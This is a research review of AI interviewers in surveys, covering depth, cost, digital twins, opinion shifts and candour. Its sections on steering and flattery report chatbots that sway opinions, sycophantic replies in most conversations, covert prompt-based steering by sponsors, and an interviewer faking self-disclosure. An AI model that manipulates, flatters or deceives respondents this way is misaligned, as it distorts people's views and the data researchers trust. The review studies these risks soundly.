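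In an earlier exercise, sociologists graded 20 text interviews by the AI against a hypothetical human expert using chat. The average was 2.95, close to the "average expert" grade of 3, and no interview got a 5. In the later round, graders using the chat standard gave a 5 to two of the 16 text interviews and four of the 17 voice interviews. That suggests the AI can sometimes match very good interviewers, at least when judged from transcripts. Graders didn't hear recordings, so an interviewer's tone or body language could affect the grades only through what the respondent said next.

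There were also only four human interviewers, so another four might have earned noticeably better or worse grades. The same goes for the two interviewers in the Copenhagen experiment.

Deng and colleagues used professional interviewers, whose market rate was about $300 an hour, and ran all interviews by voice, so the human interviewers no longer had to type. This time, respondents said more to the humans, speaking an average of 1,404 words over 11.3 minutes, compared with 952 words over 8.1 minutes to the AI.

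Respondents talked more with the human interviewers but covered more of the listed themes with the AI in three of the interview's four parts. In the part about how they came to buy new windows or doors, for example, they covered 7.3 themes with the AI and 6.1 with a human. Depth was similar in two parts, greater with the AI in one and greater with the humans in the opening part, where the platform limited the AI to three turns.

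The list of themes came from the instructions given to the AI and the human interviewers. A system that works through its instructions carefully will therefore score well for breadth, but a skilled interviewer gets no credit for pursuing something unexpected. In the part about opinions of the brand, even respondents who only answered fixed questions covered slightly more themes than those with a professional interviewer (5.5 against 5.1 out of 6). Breadth is useful to a company that needs answers on every point, but it is a poor measure of how well an interview uncovers things the company didn't think to ask about.

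The human-led interviews had one clear advantage, which was that people sounded more positive, energetic and assertive, as scored by a speech model that rated the emotion in the recordings. On all three measures, people who talked to the AI sounded much like those who recorded answers to fixed questions. They also paused more than either of the other groups, perhaps because they were thinking or getting used to the system.

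Comparisons with the professional interviewers need some caution because the researchers randomly assigned people only between the AI and the fixed questions. They recruited people for the human interviews separately, from the same online pool, when they added those interviews later after feedback from colleagues. These respondents had to complete a separate survey, book a time and turn up, and an unexpectedly large number didn't. Those who did may have been keener to talk, which could account for some of the extra words and the livelier voices.

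These two studies answer much of the objection for half-hour interviews with a clear guide. They provide less evidence about research in which an experienced interviewer meets someone several times and earns their trust before asking about painful events. Deng and colleagues also warn that results could differ on sensitive or emotional subjects, since buying windows is a practical decision that people tend to think through.

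### Follow-ups and fixed questions

The evidence comparing AI interviewers with fixed questions is stronger because both main studies assigned people at random. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the static group used the same platform and recorded spoken answers, but got no follow-up questions. People spoke for almost twice as long with the AI, 8.1 minutes against 4.3. They also covered more themes in three of the four parts and went deeper in two. Both groups enjoyed the study about equally, with average ratings of 5.65 for the AI and 5.59 for the static version on a seven-point scale.

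Geiecke and Jaravel asked 466 Americans what makes their lives meaningful, either in a text interview with an AI or in three open text boxes. The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average and the text-box group 190. Asked how well the result summed up their views, the interviewed group rated it 3.58 out of 4 and the text-box group rated its own writing 3.45. Of the interviewed group, 76% said they wouldn't have preferred text boxes. A few complained of repetitive questions, and one said the speed made it feel like an interrogation.

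Two sociology PhD students then read 20 pairs of responses, each with one interview and one set of text-box answers. In 75% of their judgments, the interview gave a deeper understanding of the person, and the text-box answers did so in only one case. But Geiecke and Jaravel had paired the responses by length rank, matching the longest interviews with the longest text-box answers and so on down. Interviews were much longer overall, so the interview in a typical pair was longer too. The judgments show that interviews gave readers more information, but not that each sentence was more revealing.

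An earlier study by Cuevas Villalba, Brown and colleagues, *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?*, found less benefit. It compared a language-model interviewer with a chatbot that always asked the same follow-up questions. According to Geiecke and Jaravel's summary, respondents were more satisfied with the language model, but their answers were no richer.

Better models may be one reason for the different results, but the earlier study also used a harder comparison, because its comparison chatbot asked follow-up questions and the later control groups got none. Unlike a text box, an AI interviewer asks people to say more and asks about what they have just said, and the later experiments cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Asking "Can you tell me more?" after each answer might produce part of the gain without a language model.

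Deng and colleagues checked whether longer answers explained their result. After they adjusted for word count, people still covered more themes with the AI in three parts and gave more depth in two. This suggests that the content of the probes matters as well as the extra time. An experiment with a third group that gets the same number of generic follow-ups would test this more reliably than the adjustment does, and it would be cheap to run.

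The interview may also change the respondent. In Geiecke and Jaravel's experiment, 52% of interviewees said they could clearly pinpoint what gave their life meaning, compared with 41% of those who used text boxes. The conversation may have helped them see what they already believed, or led them to give a neater account than they otherwise would have. Researchers can't tell which from word counts or expert grades.

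### Customer needs and cost

Companies often interview customers to learn what they need, so new needs are a more practical measure than words or themes. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o extract needs from every interview, then grouped similar ones by computer, leaving 252 distinct needs, such as confidence in the quality of professional installation.

In samples of 24 interviews, the AI found an average of 111.5 needs, compared with 109 for the professionals and 75.9 for the fixed questions. This count doesn't depend on the list of themes in the instructions, and the professionals found about as many needs as the AI. At least in this setting, that partly answers the worry that human interviewers were finding important things that weren't on the list.

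Cost is where the AI pulls ahead. An AI interview cost about $33, made up of $10 for the respondent, $3.33 for the recruitment service and $20 for the interview platform. A human interview cost about $163. The researchers planned to spend about $5,000 on each group, which paid for many more AI interviews:

| Interview type | Interviews | Distinct needs | Cost per need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 139 | 238 | $19 |
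| Static | 154 | 188 | $27 |
| Human | 24 | 109 | $36 |

The figure for human interviews leaves out the cost of people who didn't turn up, so the true gap with the AI was wider. The static interviews carried the same $20 platform fee as the AI ones, but a researcher could avoid it by using an ordinary web form, which would bring the cost per need down to about $11. The fixed questions would still have missed 61 needs that the AI found, but they may be better value for a small budget. Human interviews also cost less when a university trains research assistants instead of hiring professionals.

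The cost per need is hard to compare between samples of different sizes, because later interviews mostly repeat earlier ones. The first 24 AI interviews revealed between four and five new needs each, while the remaining 115 added about one each. A company that wants just the main needs could probably find most of them with 24 AI interviews, which would cost $800.

The total of 252 is also too high, because it counts similar needs separately. Four of the ten most common needs are about price, including "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" and "Desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement". A human analyst would surely merge them. A bigger sample gives people more chances to word the same need differently, so some of the AI's lead under an equal budget may come from rewordings. This is less of a problem in the comparison at 24 interviews each, where the AI and the professionals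 did equally well.

### Digital twins

The same experiment also tested how well the interviews could predict people's answers to questions outside the interview. It used digital twins, which are language models that use data about one person to answer questions as that person would. Deng and colleagues built one for each of the 293 people in the AI and static groups, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They left out the human group because it was small. If the AI's probes reveal more about people, twins built from its interviews should make better predictions.

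Each person had rated two advertising mailers and two commercials on five statements, such as whether the advertisement grabbed their attention, using a scale from 1 to 5. They had also put two sets of three marketing claims in order. The twins saw the same material but not the person's reactions, and had to predict them. For each rating, the researchers calculated

accuracy = 1 − |H − T|/4

where H is the human's rating and T is the twin's. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction at the wrong end of the scale scores 0.

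Twins from AI interviews scored 0.743 and twins from static interviews 0.742. Both kinds of twin made predictions that were typically about one point off on the five-point scale, and they predicted how people ranked the claims almost equally well. The static twins' written explanations were slightly closer to the real ones.

Twins given only demographic facts, such as age, income and education, scored 0.731 in the AI group and 0.726 in the static group. The interviews account for only part of the fuller twins' small improvement over these scores, because the fuller twins also had questionnaire answers about traits such as price consciousness. Those answers might have supplied some of the information that better probing would otherwise have added. A study of this size could also miss a small advantage for the AI interviews, but there is no sign of a large one.

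Deng and colleagues give two explanations. First, people often reacted to things in an advertisement that the interview had not covered, so the twin lacked the relevant information. Second, the twins reasoned more analytically than people did. Their comments on the mailers averaged 2.18 on a scale from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (analytical), compared with 1.31 for people's comments. An interview asks people to reflect on past decisions, and more reflection may not help much in predicting a snap reaction to a commercial.

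To test the first explanation, the researchers gave each twin its person's reaction to one advertisement and asked it to predict the reaction to the other of the same kind. Accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, a much bigger gain than any difference between the AI and static interviews. When the twin also received the person's written comments on the advertisement it was predicting, accuracy reached only 0.815, and predictions were still off by about three-quarters of a point. A company that wants to predict customers' reactions to a commercial would learn more by showing them a similar one than by asking more follow-up questions about their windows.

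## Experiments on whether an AI interviewer changes opinions

Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewees were more likely than people who answered in text boxes to say they knew what gave their lives meaning. But nobody had asked them this before the interview, and feeling sure of a view is different from changing it. A better test is to ask the same closed question of people with and without an interview, or before and after one. In December 2024, researchers from Ohio State University, the University of Houston and the recruitment platform CloudResearch made both comparisons.

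### Immigration and tariffs

Austin and colleagues asked 2,243 US adults about two policies. One question was whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally if they meet certain requirements. The other was whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. Each had seven answer options, with a neutral one in the middle. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the survey:

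| Version | What respondents did for each policy |
|---|---|
| Closed only | Answered the closed question |
| Closed, then "why" | Answered the closed question, then typed an answer to "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| Closed, then AI | Answered the closed question, then had an AI interview |
| AI, then closed | Had an AI interview, then answered the closed question |
| AI only | Had an AI interview |

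Later in the survey, after questions about personality and politics, everyone answered both closed questions, four of the five groups for the second time.

The AI interviewer was told not to ask leading questions and to let people explain themselves "without putting words in their mouths". It mostly complied. It broke some instruction in about half the interviews, but in more than 95% of those cases the fault was a double-barrelled question, which asks two things at once. A language model that checked the transcripts flagged the interviewer for correcting respondents in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%. Many of the flagged passages were harmless, such as requests for examples. The experiment therefore tests a nearly neutral interviewer, although a check for pushback would miss a subtler slant, such as probing one kind of reason more often than another.

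People who had just finished the AI interview were more favourable to letting immigrants stay than people who answered the closed question first, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). There was no such shift on tariffs. The interview may not be the whole reason for the difference, because only this group saw an introduction to the closed question that began "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through", which may have encouraged more considered answers.

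Austin and colleagues also checked whether people moved away from the middle of the scale between their first and second answers. For each person they calculated

change in extremity = |second answer − midpoint| − |first answer − midpoint|

Someone who moves from "somewhat agree", one step from the midpoint, to "agree", two steps from it, scores +1. Someone who moves from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree" scores 0, so the measure does not capture a switch to an equally strong opposing view. A positive average means answers became more extreme on average, which the researchers call polarization.

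These are the effects compared with the group that only answered closed questions:

| Effect | Closed, then "why" | Closed, then AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed their answer, immigration | +6 percentage points | +13 percentage points |
| People who changed their answer, tariffs | +3 (could be chance) | +8 percentage points |
| Change in extremity, immigration | +0.057 (could be chance) | +0.064 |
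| Change in extremity, tariffs | +0.024 (could be chance) | +0.045 |

The polarization is real but small. An average of 0.064 is equivalent to about six people in every hundred moving one step toward an extreme and the rest staying put. Because an extra 13 in every hundred changed their answer on immigration, some of those changes must have been toward the middle or across it.

Polarization appeared when the closed question came before the AI interview, but interviewing people first may also change their opinions. The AI-first group gave both of its closed answers after the interview, so comparing them could not detect any change the interview had already caused. The shift on immigration also occurred in that group.

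It is also unclear how much of the polarization comes from the AI. On immigration, the plain "why" question had almost the same effect as the interview (0.057 against 0.064), though its effect just missed statistical significance. On tariffs, the difference between the two was about 0.02. The study had little chance of detecting a difference that small with about 460 people in each group. Based on its margins of error, an 80% chance would require roughly 4,000 per group. Explaining a view may slightly polarize people whether they explain it to an AI or in a text box.

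The AI interview did stand out in how many people changed their answers. It also drew out more reasons than the "why" question, by 0.75 per person on immigration and 0.63 on tariffs. The order of the questions affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had already answered the closed question, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. This fits Zaller's account, in which people answer from whatever considerations are easiest to recall.

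The researchers looked for types of people who were especially susceptible and found none. Of 588 comparisons, 22 were statistically significant, fewer than the 29 or so expected by chance.

The study is a working paper from June 2025. Ohio State University's own summary, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), advises researchers to treat AI as "a potential source of attitudinal change". Based on these numbers, the same advice applies to any survey that asks people to explain an answer and then repeats the question.

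### Probes that ask for more and probes that ask for a yes

An interview can also change a person's recorded answer without changing their opinion. An experiment by Barari and colleagues at NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, shows how this depends on the kind of probe. They ran it with 1,800 participants in July 2024 and published it in August 2026. They asked nobody the same question twice, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

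Participants answered questions about the country's most important problem, the economy, their preferred news source and their job. A third got no probes. Another third got elaboration probes, such as "Can you say more about that?", or a request to clarify an answer that seemed off topic. The remaining third got confirmation probes, which asked them to approve the category the chatbot had chosen for their answer. The chatbot could send at most one probe per question.

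Elaboration probes worked much as intended. The chatbot asked for more detail after 94% of answers about the most important problem and 98% of answers about jobs. Coders who didn't know which version a person had taken found that answers about the country's problems and the economy became more specific and better explained without becoming more long-winded. Although the respondent supplies the content, an elaboration probe can still affect an opinion by bringing one part of it to mind.

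With a confirmation probe, the chatbot supplies the content and the respondent only has to accept it. The probe is meant to catch false positives, which are categories that the chatbot assigned wrongly. If people say yes to be agreeable, the false positives stay in the data, and the researcher believes that respondents have confirmed them.

The chatbot categorized the reasons people gave for their view of the economy. Respondents accepted 96% of its categories, but human coders judged only 67% correct. If the coders were right, 33 of every 100 categories were wrong and respondents rejected only 4, so they accepted at least 29 mistakes. The true number is probably lower, because the coders surely misjudged some answers.

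The chatbot's mistakes did limited damage partly because people who rejected a category often picked a closely related one, such as inflation instead of jobs. This makes the mistakes less serious for a rough ranking of national problems, but not for a study of whether people worry about prices or about unemployment.

The same weakness affects summaries. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* describes a survey that shows people an AI's summary of their written opinion and asks, "Does this capture your view well enough?" Only people who answer no can edit it. Researchers could measure how often people accept a bad summary by giving a small random group a deliberately wrong one and telling them afterwards. They could also show everyone the editing box, which would make correcting the summary nearly as easy as approving it.

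### A chatbot with a side to defend

Steering means moving a respondent's answers, by design or by accident. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate and accidental steering in spoken conversations about feminism. Before and after one of four activities, 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The control group recorded a short statement of their views without an AI, so the researchers could separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of putting an opinion into words.

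The three chatbots had nearly identical prompts, which introduced the topic and told the model to keep its replies short and the conversation going. Two of the prompts added that the model supported one of the two positions and should maintain its stance "if tenable", but none told it to persuade anyone.

Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" chatbot moved 0.96 points towards its position, and those who talked to the "too far" chatbot moved 0.38 points towards its own. People who talked to the chatbot with no assigned side also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

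That last result is more worrying for interviewers, because nobody asked the chatbot to change opinions. But in 73% of its conversations the chatbot brought in facts, examples or talking points that the person hadn't mentioned, so it wasn't acting as an interviewer. A model that is given no position can still argue, so a researcher who wants a neutral interviewer has to explicitly forbid arguing. Some of the shift could also come from longer reflection, because the control group's task was much shorter than ten minutes.

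Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model argued better for the position closer to its own leanings. When told to argue that feminism has gone too far, it hedged and changed the subject more, and it engaged with the reasoning of only 24.5% of people who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% for the "not far enough" chatbot. A simpler explanation for the opinion shifts is that the model's default lean may have added to the effect of one instruction and subtracted from the effect of the other. When the comparison is with the chatbot that had no assigned side, rather than with the control group, the two instructions moved people by similar amounts, 0.59 points in one direction and 0.75 in the other.

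A sponsor who wants a particular result, such as a council hoping to hear support for a new road, could exploit this by adding only a sentence or two to the prompt, and respondents might not notice. Participants in the feminism study rated all three chatbots about equally persuasive, even though the chatbots changed their opinions by quite different amounts. Wuttke and colleagues found that respondents rated the AI interviewer as impartial, which is good for the respondents' experience but weak evidence that the interviewer didn't influence them. Publishing the prompt and a sample of transcripts would be a better safeguard than relying on respondents' ratings.

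Accidental steering is harder to rule out. The shift on immigration in the Ohio State and Houston experiment was also in a liberal direction, even though the interviewer was instructed to be neutral. However, opinions on tariffs didn't shift, and the sample had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so people may just have remembered more reasons for what they already believed.

### A chatbot that flatters

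In the feminism study, the researchers used another language model to read the transcripts and classed 98% of the conversations with no assigned side as sycophantic, along with about 87% of the others. Sycophancy was correlated with participants feeling good about the conversation and finding the AI persuasive, but not with actual changes of opinion.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, leaving few for comparison. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.54 to 0.44, which includes effects as large as the shift caused by the chatbot with no assigned side. The researchers also didn't control which conversations were sycophantic.

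Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much to invest in a fund. One decision was close to an opinion question: how strongly would they support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation? For each decision, participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then either made their final choice immediately, chatted with an ordinary AI for about three minutes, or chatted with an AI prompted to help them feel confident in their leaning.

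Participants had 10,022 conversations, split about evenly between an ordinary chatbot and one prompted to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the person's leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the figure was 77%.

The researchers measured polarization as the gap in final choices between people who had leaned towards a higher answer and people who had leaned towards a lower one. The effect of a chat is therefore

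change in polarization = change among those leaning up − change among those leaning down

The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning toward higher choices by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning toward lower ones by 0.103, narrowing the gap between the two groups by 0.216. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.033, which could be due to chance. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

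Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped people because more than a third of the points it raised went against their leaning, and people are likely to have overlooked those points. In tasks with a correct answer, errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers doubt that extra thinking time caused the improvement, since the effect depended on what the chatbot said and was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer. This evidence is indirect because they had no group that spent three minutes thinking alone.

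Of the three measured signs of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments best predicted the effect on choices, and flattering language predicted it least. Together with the feminism study, this suggests that praise influences people less than the considerations a conversation brings up.

### What carries over to interviews

An adviser offers considerations on a decision and a persuader argues for one side, while a neutral interviewer gets the respondent to supply the content. The size of an effect in an advice or persuasion study therefore doesn't indicate how large the effect of an interview would be, and even the direction may differ.

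The ordinary chatbot probably calms people by raising points against their view, which an interviewer that follows its rules never does. People explaining their own opinion may mostly think of reasons on their own side, which would explain why respondents moved outward in one experiment and inward in the other. This explanation is a guess, because neither study compared advice and interviewing on the same questions. The studies also define polarization differently, one as distance from the midpoint and the other as the gap between two groups.

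Persuasion studies give a sense of scale. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved people about 10 points before elections in Canada and Poland. When converted to a 100-point scale, the shift from the voice chatbot with no assigned side was about 4 points, and the difference on immigration after a supposedly neutral interview was about 6. The comparison is rough, because most people probably hold their choice of president more firmly than their view on a policy, but it shows that a shift of 0.35 on a seven-point scale isn't negligible.

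Deep canvassing falls between interviewing and persuasion. A campaigner has a long, personal conversation with someone and encourages them to see an issue from another person's perspective. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI hold such conversations about undocumented immigrants, while a control group talked to it about smartphones. Among 1,108 US adults, prejudice fell slightly (by 0.12 standard deviations) and support for pro-immigration policies rose by 0.14. An AI interviewer that asks "How do you think it feels for the families?" is using the same method, even if it seems to be only listening.

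The finding that carries over best is that the selection of content matters. An interviewer can be selective even without making arguments, because it decides which remarks to follow up. Suppose a nurse says that the new schedule is exhausting but makes childcare easier. If the AI always asks about the exhaustion, the nurse will have spent most of the interview thinking about it before answering the closed question, even if each probe is neutral on its own. Developers who want to prevent this should remove praise and also count the probes about each side of an issue.

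A direct experiment on slant would keep the interview guide the same and vary only which remarks the interviewer follows up. One version would follow up favourable remarks, another unfavourable ones, and a third would choose at random. Unlike a study of a chatbot that openly argues a position, this would show how far an interviewer can shift people's opinions while following the usual rules of interviewing.

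### Contamination or reflection

A changed answer after an AI interview can be interpreted in two ways. The interview may have distorted the person's opinion, by making some memories or reasons more prominent or by passing on the model's leanings, so that they now hold a view they wouldn't otherwise have had. Or it may have given them a reason to think, in which case the later answer is the better-considered one. Austin and colleagues call this private weighing of reasons "deliberation within."

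Polarization could mean that the interview changed people's opinions or that it clarified opinions they already held. Someone who goes from "somewhat agree" to "agree" may have talked themselves into it while defending their first answer, or may have realized that they had good reasons all along. Asking people which happened doesn't help, because someone who has just explained a view for ten minutes will usually feel that it is their own.

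Asking people again later gives only limited help in working out why their opinions shifted. If the interview only made certain memories easy to recall, the shift should fade within days or weeks. A lasting shift, however, could come from either reflection or persuasion. Costello and colleagues could still detect the fall in prejudice five weeks after their conversations, which they had designed to change minds. A considered opinion can also fade if people forget their reasons for it.

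The timing of the later interview also matters, because a researcher who asks again only once, straight after the first interview, could miss a delayed effect. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with AI-assisted political arguments, found that conversations in line with people's own views softened attitudes immediately. Writing arguments against their own views seemed to help people see the other side later and for longer, though the evidence for this was exploratory and the follow-up sample was small.

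A second test could use balanced probes, in which the interviewer asks everyone for reasons on both sides but randomly varies which side comes first. People who have weighed the reasons should give about the same answer in either order. If answers depend on the order, the interviewer's choices are shaping them.

The hospital could run both tests on its nurses. It would ask all of them to rate the schedule, then interview half about the benefits first and half about the drawbacks first. The nurses would rate the schedule again immediately afterwards and six weeks later, on a plain form both times. The possible results would mean different things:

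| | Same ratings in both orders | Ratings depend on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Shift lasts six weeks | Reflection is the likelier explanation | The interviewer had a lasting influence |
| Shift fades | A passing effect, or reasons that the nurses forgot | Temporary contamination |

Even the top-left result wouldn't be conclusive, because a biased model could push both groups in the same direction. The hospital would need another group of nurses to write down benefits and drawbacks for the same length of time without an AI. If those nurses give similar ratings, the model's bias is probably not the cause.

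Balanced probes also have a drawback. Asking a nurse who has only complaints to think of benefits introduces something the nurse hadn't brought up, which a neutral interviewer tries to avoid. If the hospital only wants to know how nurses feel about the schedule now, it can ask the closed question before any interview and use that answer. An answer given after the interview shows nurses' considered opinion only if the order of the probes made no difference.

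## Whether people are more candid with a machine

Many people expect an AI interviewer to get more candid answers than a human to embarrassing questions, such as whether a nurse has ever made a medication error and not reported it. Cawley (2026), in *An exit interview is an expensive time to discover a management problem*, covers a report claiming that workers leaving a job would be more honest with an AI. One person interviewed for *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study of sexual health advice, predicted that users wouldn't feel shame "because they're talking to a robot".

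These are predictions about candour, or how willing people are to reveal sensitive or unflattering things. People who have talked to an AI interviewer sound less enthusiastic. Leybzon and colleagues asked about personal finances, crime and violence in their AI telephone surveys. Most respondents said afterwards that they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human, but nobody in the first wave and only six people in the second felt more comfortable with it.

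### Interviews and forms

The strongest evidence predates AI interviewers and compares human interviewers with forms. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) summarizes research in which people reported more drinking, more drug use and more sexual partners when they filled in a questionnaire themselves than when a person interviewed them. A meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler found that people also disclose more on computerized questionnaires than through traditional methods, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatized.

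A recent British example concerns job satisfaction, a milder subject. Researchers for the Skills and Employment Survey have interviewed workers face to face about every five years since the 1980s, and in 2024 they also gave the questionnaire to an online panel. The *Financial Times* columnist Sarah O'Connor (2026) reports in *Do People Tell AI What They Don't Tell Humans?* that 14% of people interviewed face to face said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% of those who answered online. The face-to-face figure was 17% in 2012, so if the survey had moved online, a slight fall in dissatisfaction would have looked like a sharp rise. Francis Green, one of the survey's researchers, attributes such differences to social desirability bias.

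Butt, Jessop and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across many questions in the survey's own comparison, reported in *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*. Before the fieldwork, researchers marked the items on which people might want to look good or sound positive. Online respondents were less likely to give the flattering answer on 135 of these 167 items, and the difference was statistically significant on 105. A nine-point gap is unusually large, however, since only about a fifth of all the answer options differed significantly by more than five points.

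Part of the gap may come from who took part, because the survey didn't randomly assign people to a mode. About 32% of eligible people gave a face-to-face interview. The online response rate was about 5%, counting people who refused or dropped out at earlier stages of the panel. Half or more of the panel members had also completed at least three earlier surveys, and practice can change how people answer. Butt and colleagues adjusted for age, education, occupation, health and other characteristics, but the number of items that differed hardly changed, from 233 to 231 of 312. They couldn't adjust for unrecorded traits, such as a readiness to complain.

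Even so, the interviewer probably had some effect. After the adjustment, 81% of items at risk of social desirability bias differed between the modes, compared with 49% of items with no predicted risk. The gaps also averaged only 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points in the two parts of the questionnaire that most face-to-face respondents had completed by themselves on a computer, compared with 4.7 in the part about people's employers. But nearly half of the items with no predicted risk differed, so it would be a mistake to attribute all nine points to candour.

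The online survey was also a form with no AI. An AI interviewer isn't a person either, but unlike a form it reacts to every answer, and respondents may start trying to impress it.

### An experiment from before language models

The study people cite most often for the candour claim is more than a decade old. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had an animated interviewer ask people health-screening questions aloud. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a colleague next door, who could see and hear them, controlled it. Separately, they varied whether a person or a program was really in control.

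Participants who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of self-disclosure and less impression management, the effort to look good. Who was actually in control affected neither. No other person was in the room in any version, so the result concerns what the researchers call the "mere belief" that someone is listening and judging, rather than the "mere presence" of another human.

The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed only 154, excluding some participants because they hadn't believed what they were told about the interviewer. People who doubt such a story may differ from people who accept it, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. The university's news site, USC Today, reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms", but questionnaires about fear and impression management cannot show whether an answer was true.

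The study's setting is also dated. The researchers assured participants that the system preserved their anonymity, and few participants in 2014 would have had much experience talking to a computer. People who use a commercial chatbot every day may well assume that the company keeps their conversations.

### Judge, label and style

Replacing a human interviewer with an AI changes at least three things. No person hears the answer as the respondent gives it. The interviewer carries the label "AI", along with whatever the respondent thinks of AI. And the conversation itself has a different style, perhaps with faster questions or more praise. Each needs its own experiment:

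| Possible cause | What the experiment varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| No human judge | Whether a person learns the answer during the interview | Questions and label |
| The label "AI" | Whether fixed questions carry an AI label | Questions, and who will read the answers |
| Style | Probes, warmth or self-disclosure by the interviewer | Main questions, label, and who will read the answers |

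In an old survey technique, an interviewer asks the question, but the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. This isolates the effect of being judged by a person quite well, because the interviewer is still in the room but doesn't see the answer. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which people answered more honestly this way. Gratch and colleagues' own experiment isolates the effect less well, because the participants who thought nobody was watching were also the ones who thought they were talking to an AI.

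Most comparisons of human and AI interviewers change the questions, who might judge the answers, and whether the interviewer is labelled human or AI. Insight Platforms' *AI Moderated Research on Research* describes a trial that removed the difference in questions by having human interviewers read out ones the AI platform had written. The trial randomly assigned 60 people to talk about fast fashion with a human or the AI. The potential judge and the label still changed together, and a trial that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

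People who confide in AI often mention the absence of judgment, but they are a self-selected group. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the 1,279 people who chose to share an emotional experience with an AI rated it as much less judgmental and more confidential than a human. Those who chose a human thought humans were no more judgmental than AI and better at keeping a confidence. If an employer lets departing workers pick their interviewer, those who pick the AI will probably praise its lack of judgment, even if other workers would not find it less judgmental.

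In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Shibuya (2026) surveyed 2,400 people about deep self-disclosure to AI. Among people who saw the AI as clearly non-human and felt that its replies matched the logic of their own thinking, the odds of having disclosed something were about 11 times those of the baseline group. That fits the idea that people talk more freely when nobody is judging them. But people may also come to see an AI this way because they have been confiding in it, and a one-time survey can't show which came first.

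### Changing only the label

There are still few randomized tests on sensitive subjects, and the clearest recent test of labelling the interviewer as a machine goes against the claim that people are more candid with one. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group saw the conversation as a chat with a doctor, another saw the same words as a chat with "MindGuideBot", and a third imagined meeting the doctor in person. Average willingness to disclose was 4.23 with the doctor by chat, 3.85 with the chatbot and 4.78 with the doctor in person.

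Only the comparison between the two chat versions isolates the effect of the label. The two versions differ by 0.37 points, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.83, so the difference could be chance. Still, the interval is compatible with a sizeable advantage for the doctor but with almost none for the chatbot.

However, when asked whether they had chatted with a machine-based agent, people in the doctor-by-chat group averaged 5.12 on a seven-point agreement scale, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. Many of them apparently didn't realize the doctor was human, or thought the question was about the phone. If so, the experiment would understate the effect of the label.

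Participants in this study only said what they would do, and did not actually disclose anything. People also have a reason to be open in a consultation, because a doctor who knows about the voices can treat them, whereas a survey respondent gains nothing by admitting to an embarrassing habit. This may be why people preferred the face-to-face doctor here, while in surveys they reveal more on a form than in person.

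To test whether people are more candid with a machine, researchers have to make some respondents believe that the interviewer is human, and leaving off the AI label is not enough to do that. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of people who had seen no AI label still recognized that they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. Researchers would therefore have to deceive respondents and explain afterwards, which is hard to justify outside a supervised experiment, especially where the law requires notice.

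In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, replies written by an AI made people feel closer to their conversation partner than replies written by humans did, but only when the researchers falsely labelled the AI's replies as human. Closeness is not the same as candour, but telling people they are talking to an AI might similarly cancel some of the candour gained from a well-designed conversation.

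### Warmth and self-disclosure

Those AI replies contained more self-disclosure than the human ones, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which people revealed more about themselves after a computer "revealed" something first. The benefit depends on whether the disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate.

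An interviewer that used this technique with nurses might say, "I once made a dosing mistake too." That would be both a lie and a leading remark. Empathy raises a similar problem. Almost everyone interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic, in some cases about grief or trauma. Tirumala and colleagues cite evidence that more conversational chatbots drew more disclosure but also slightly more socially desirable answers. Respondents may care more about the impression they make on an interviewer that seems more like a person.

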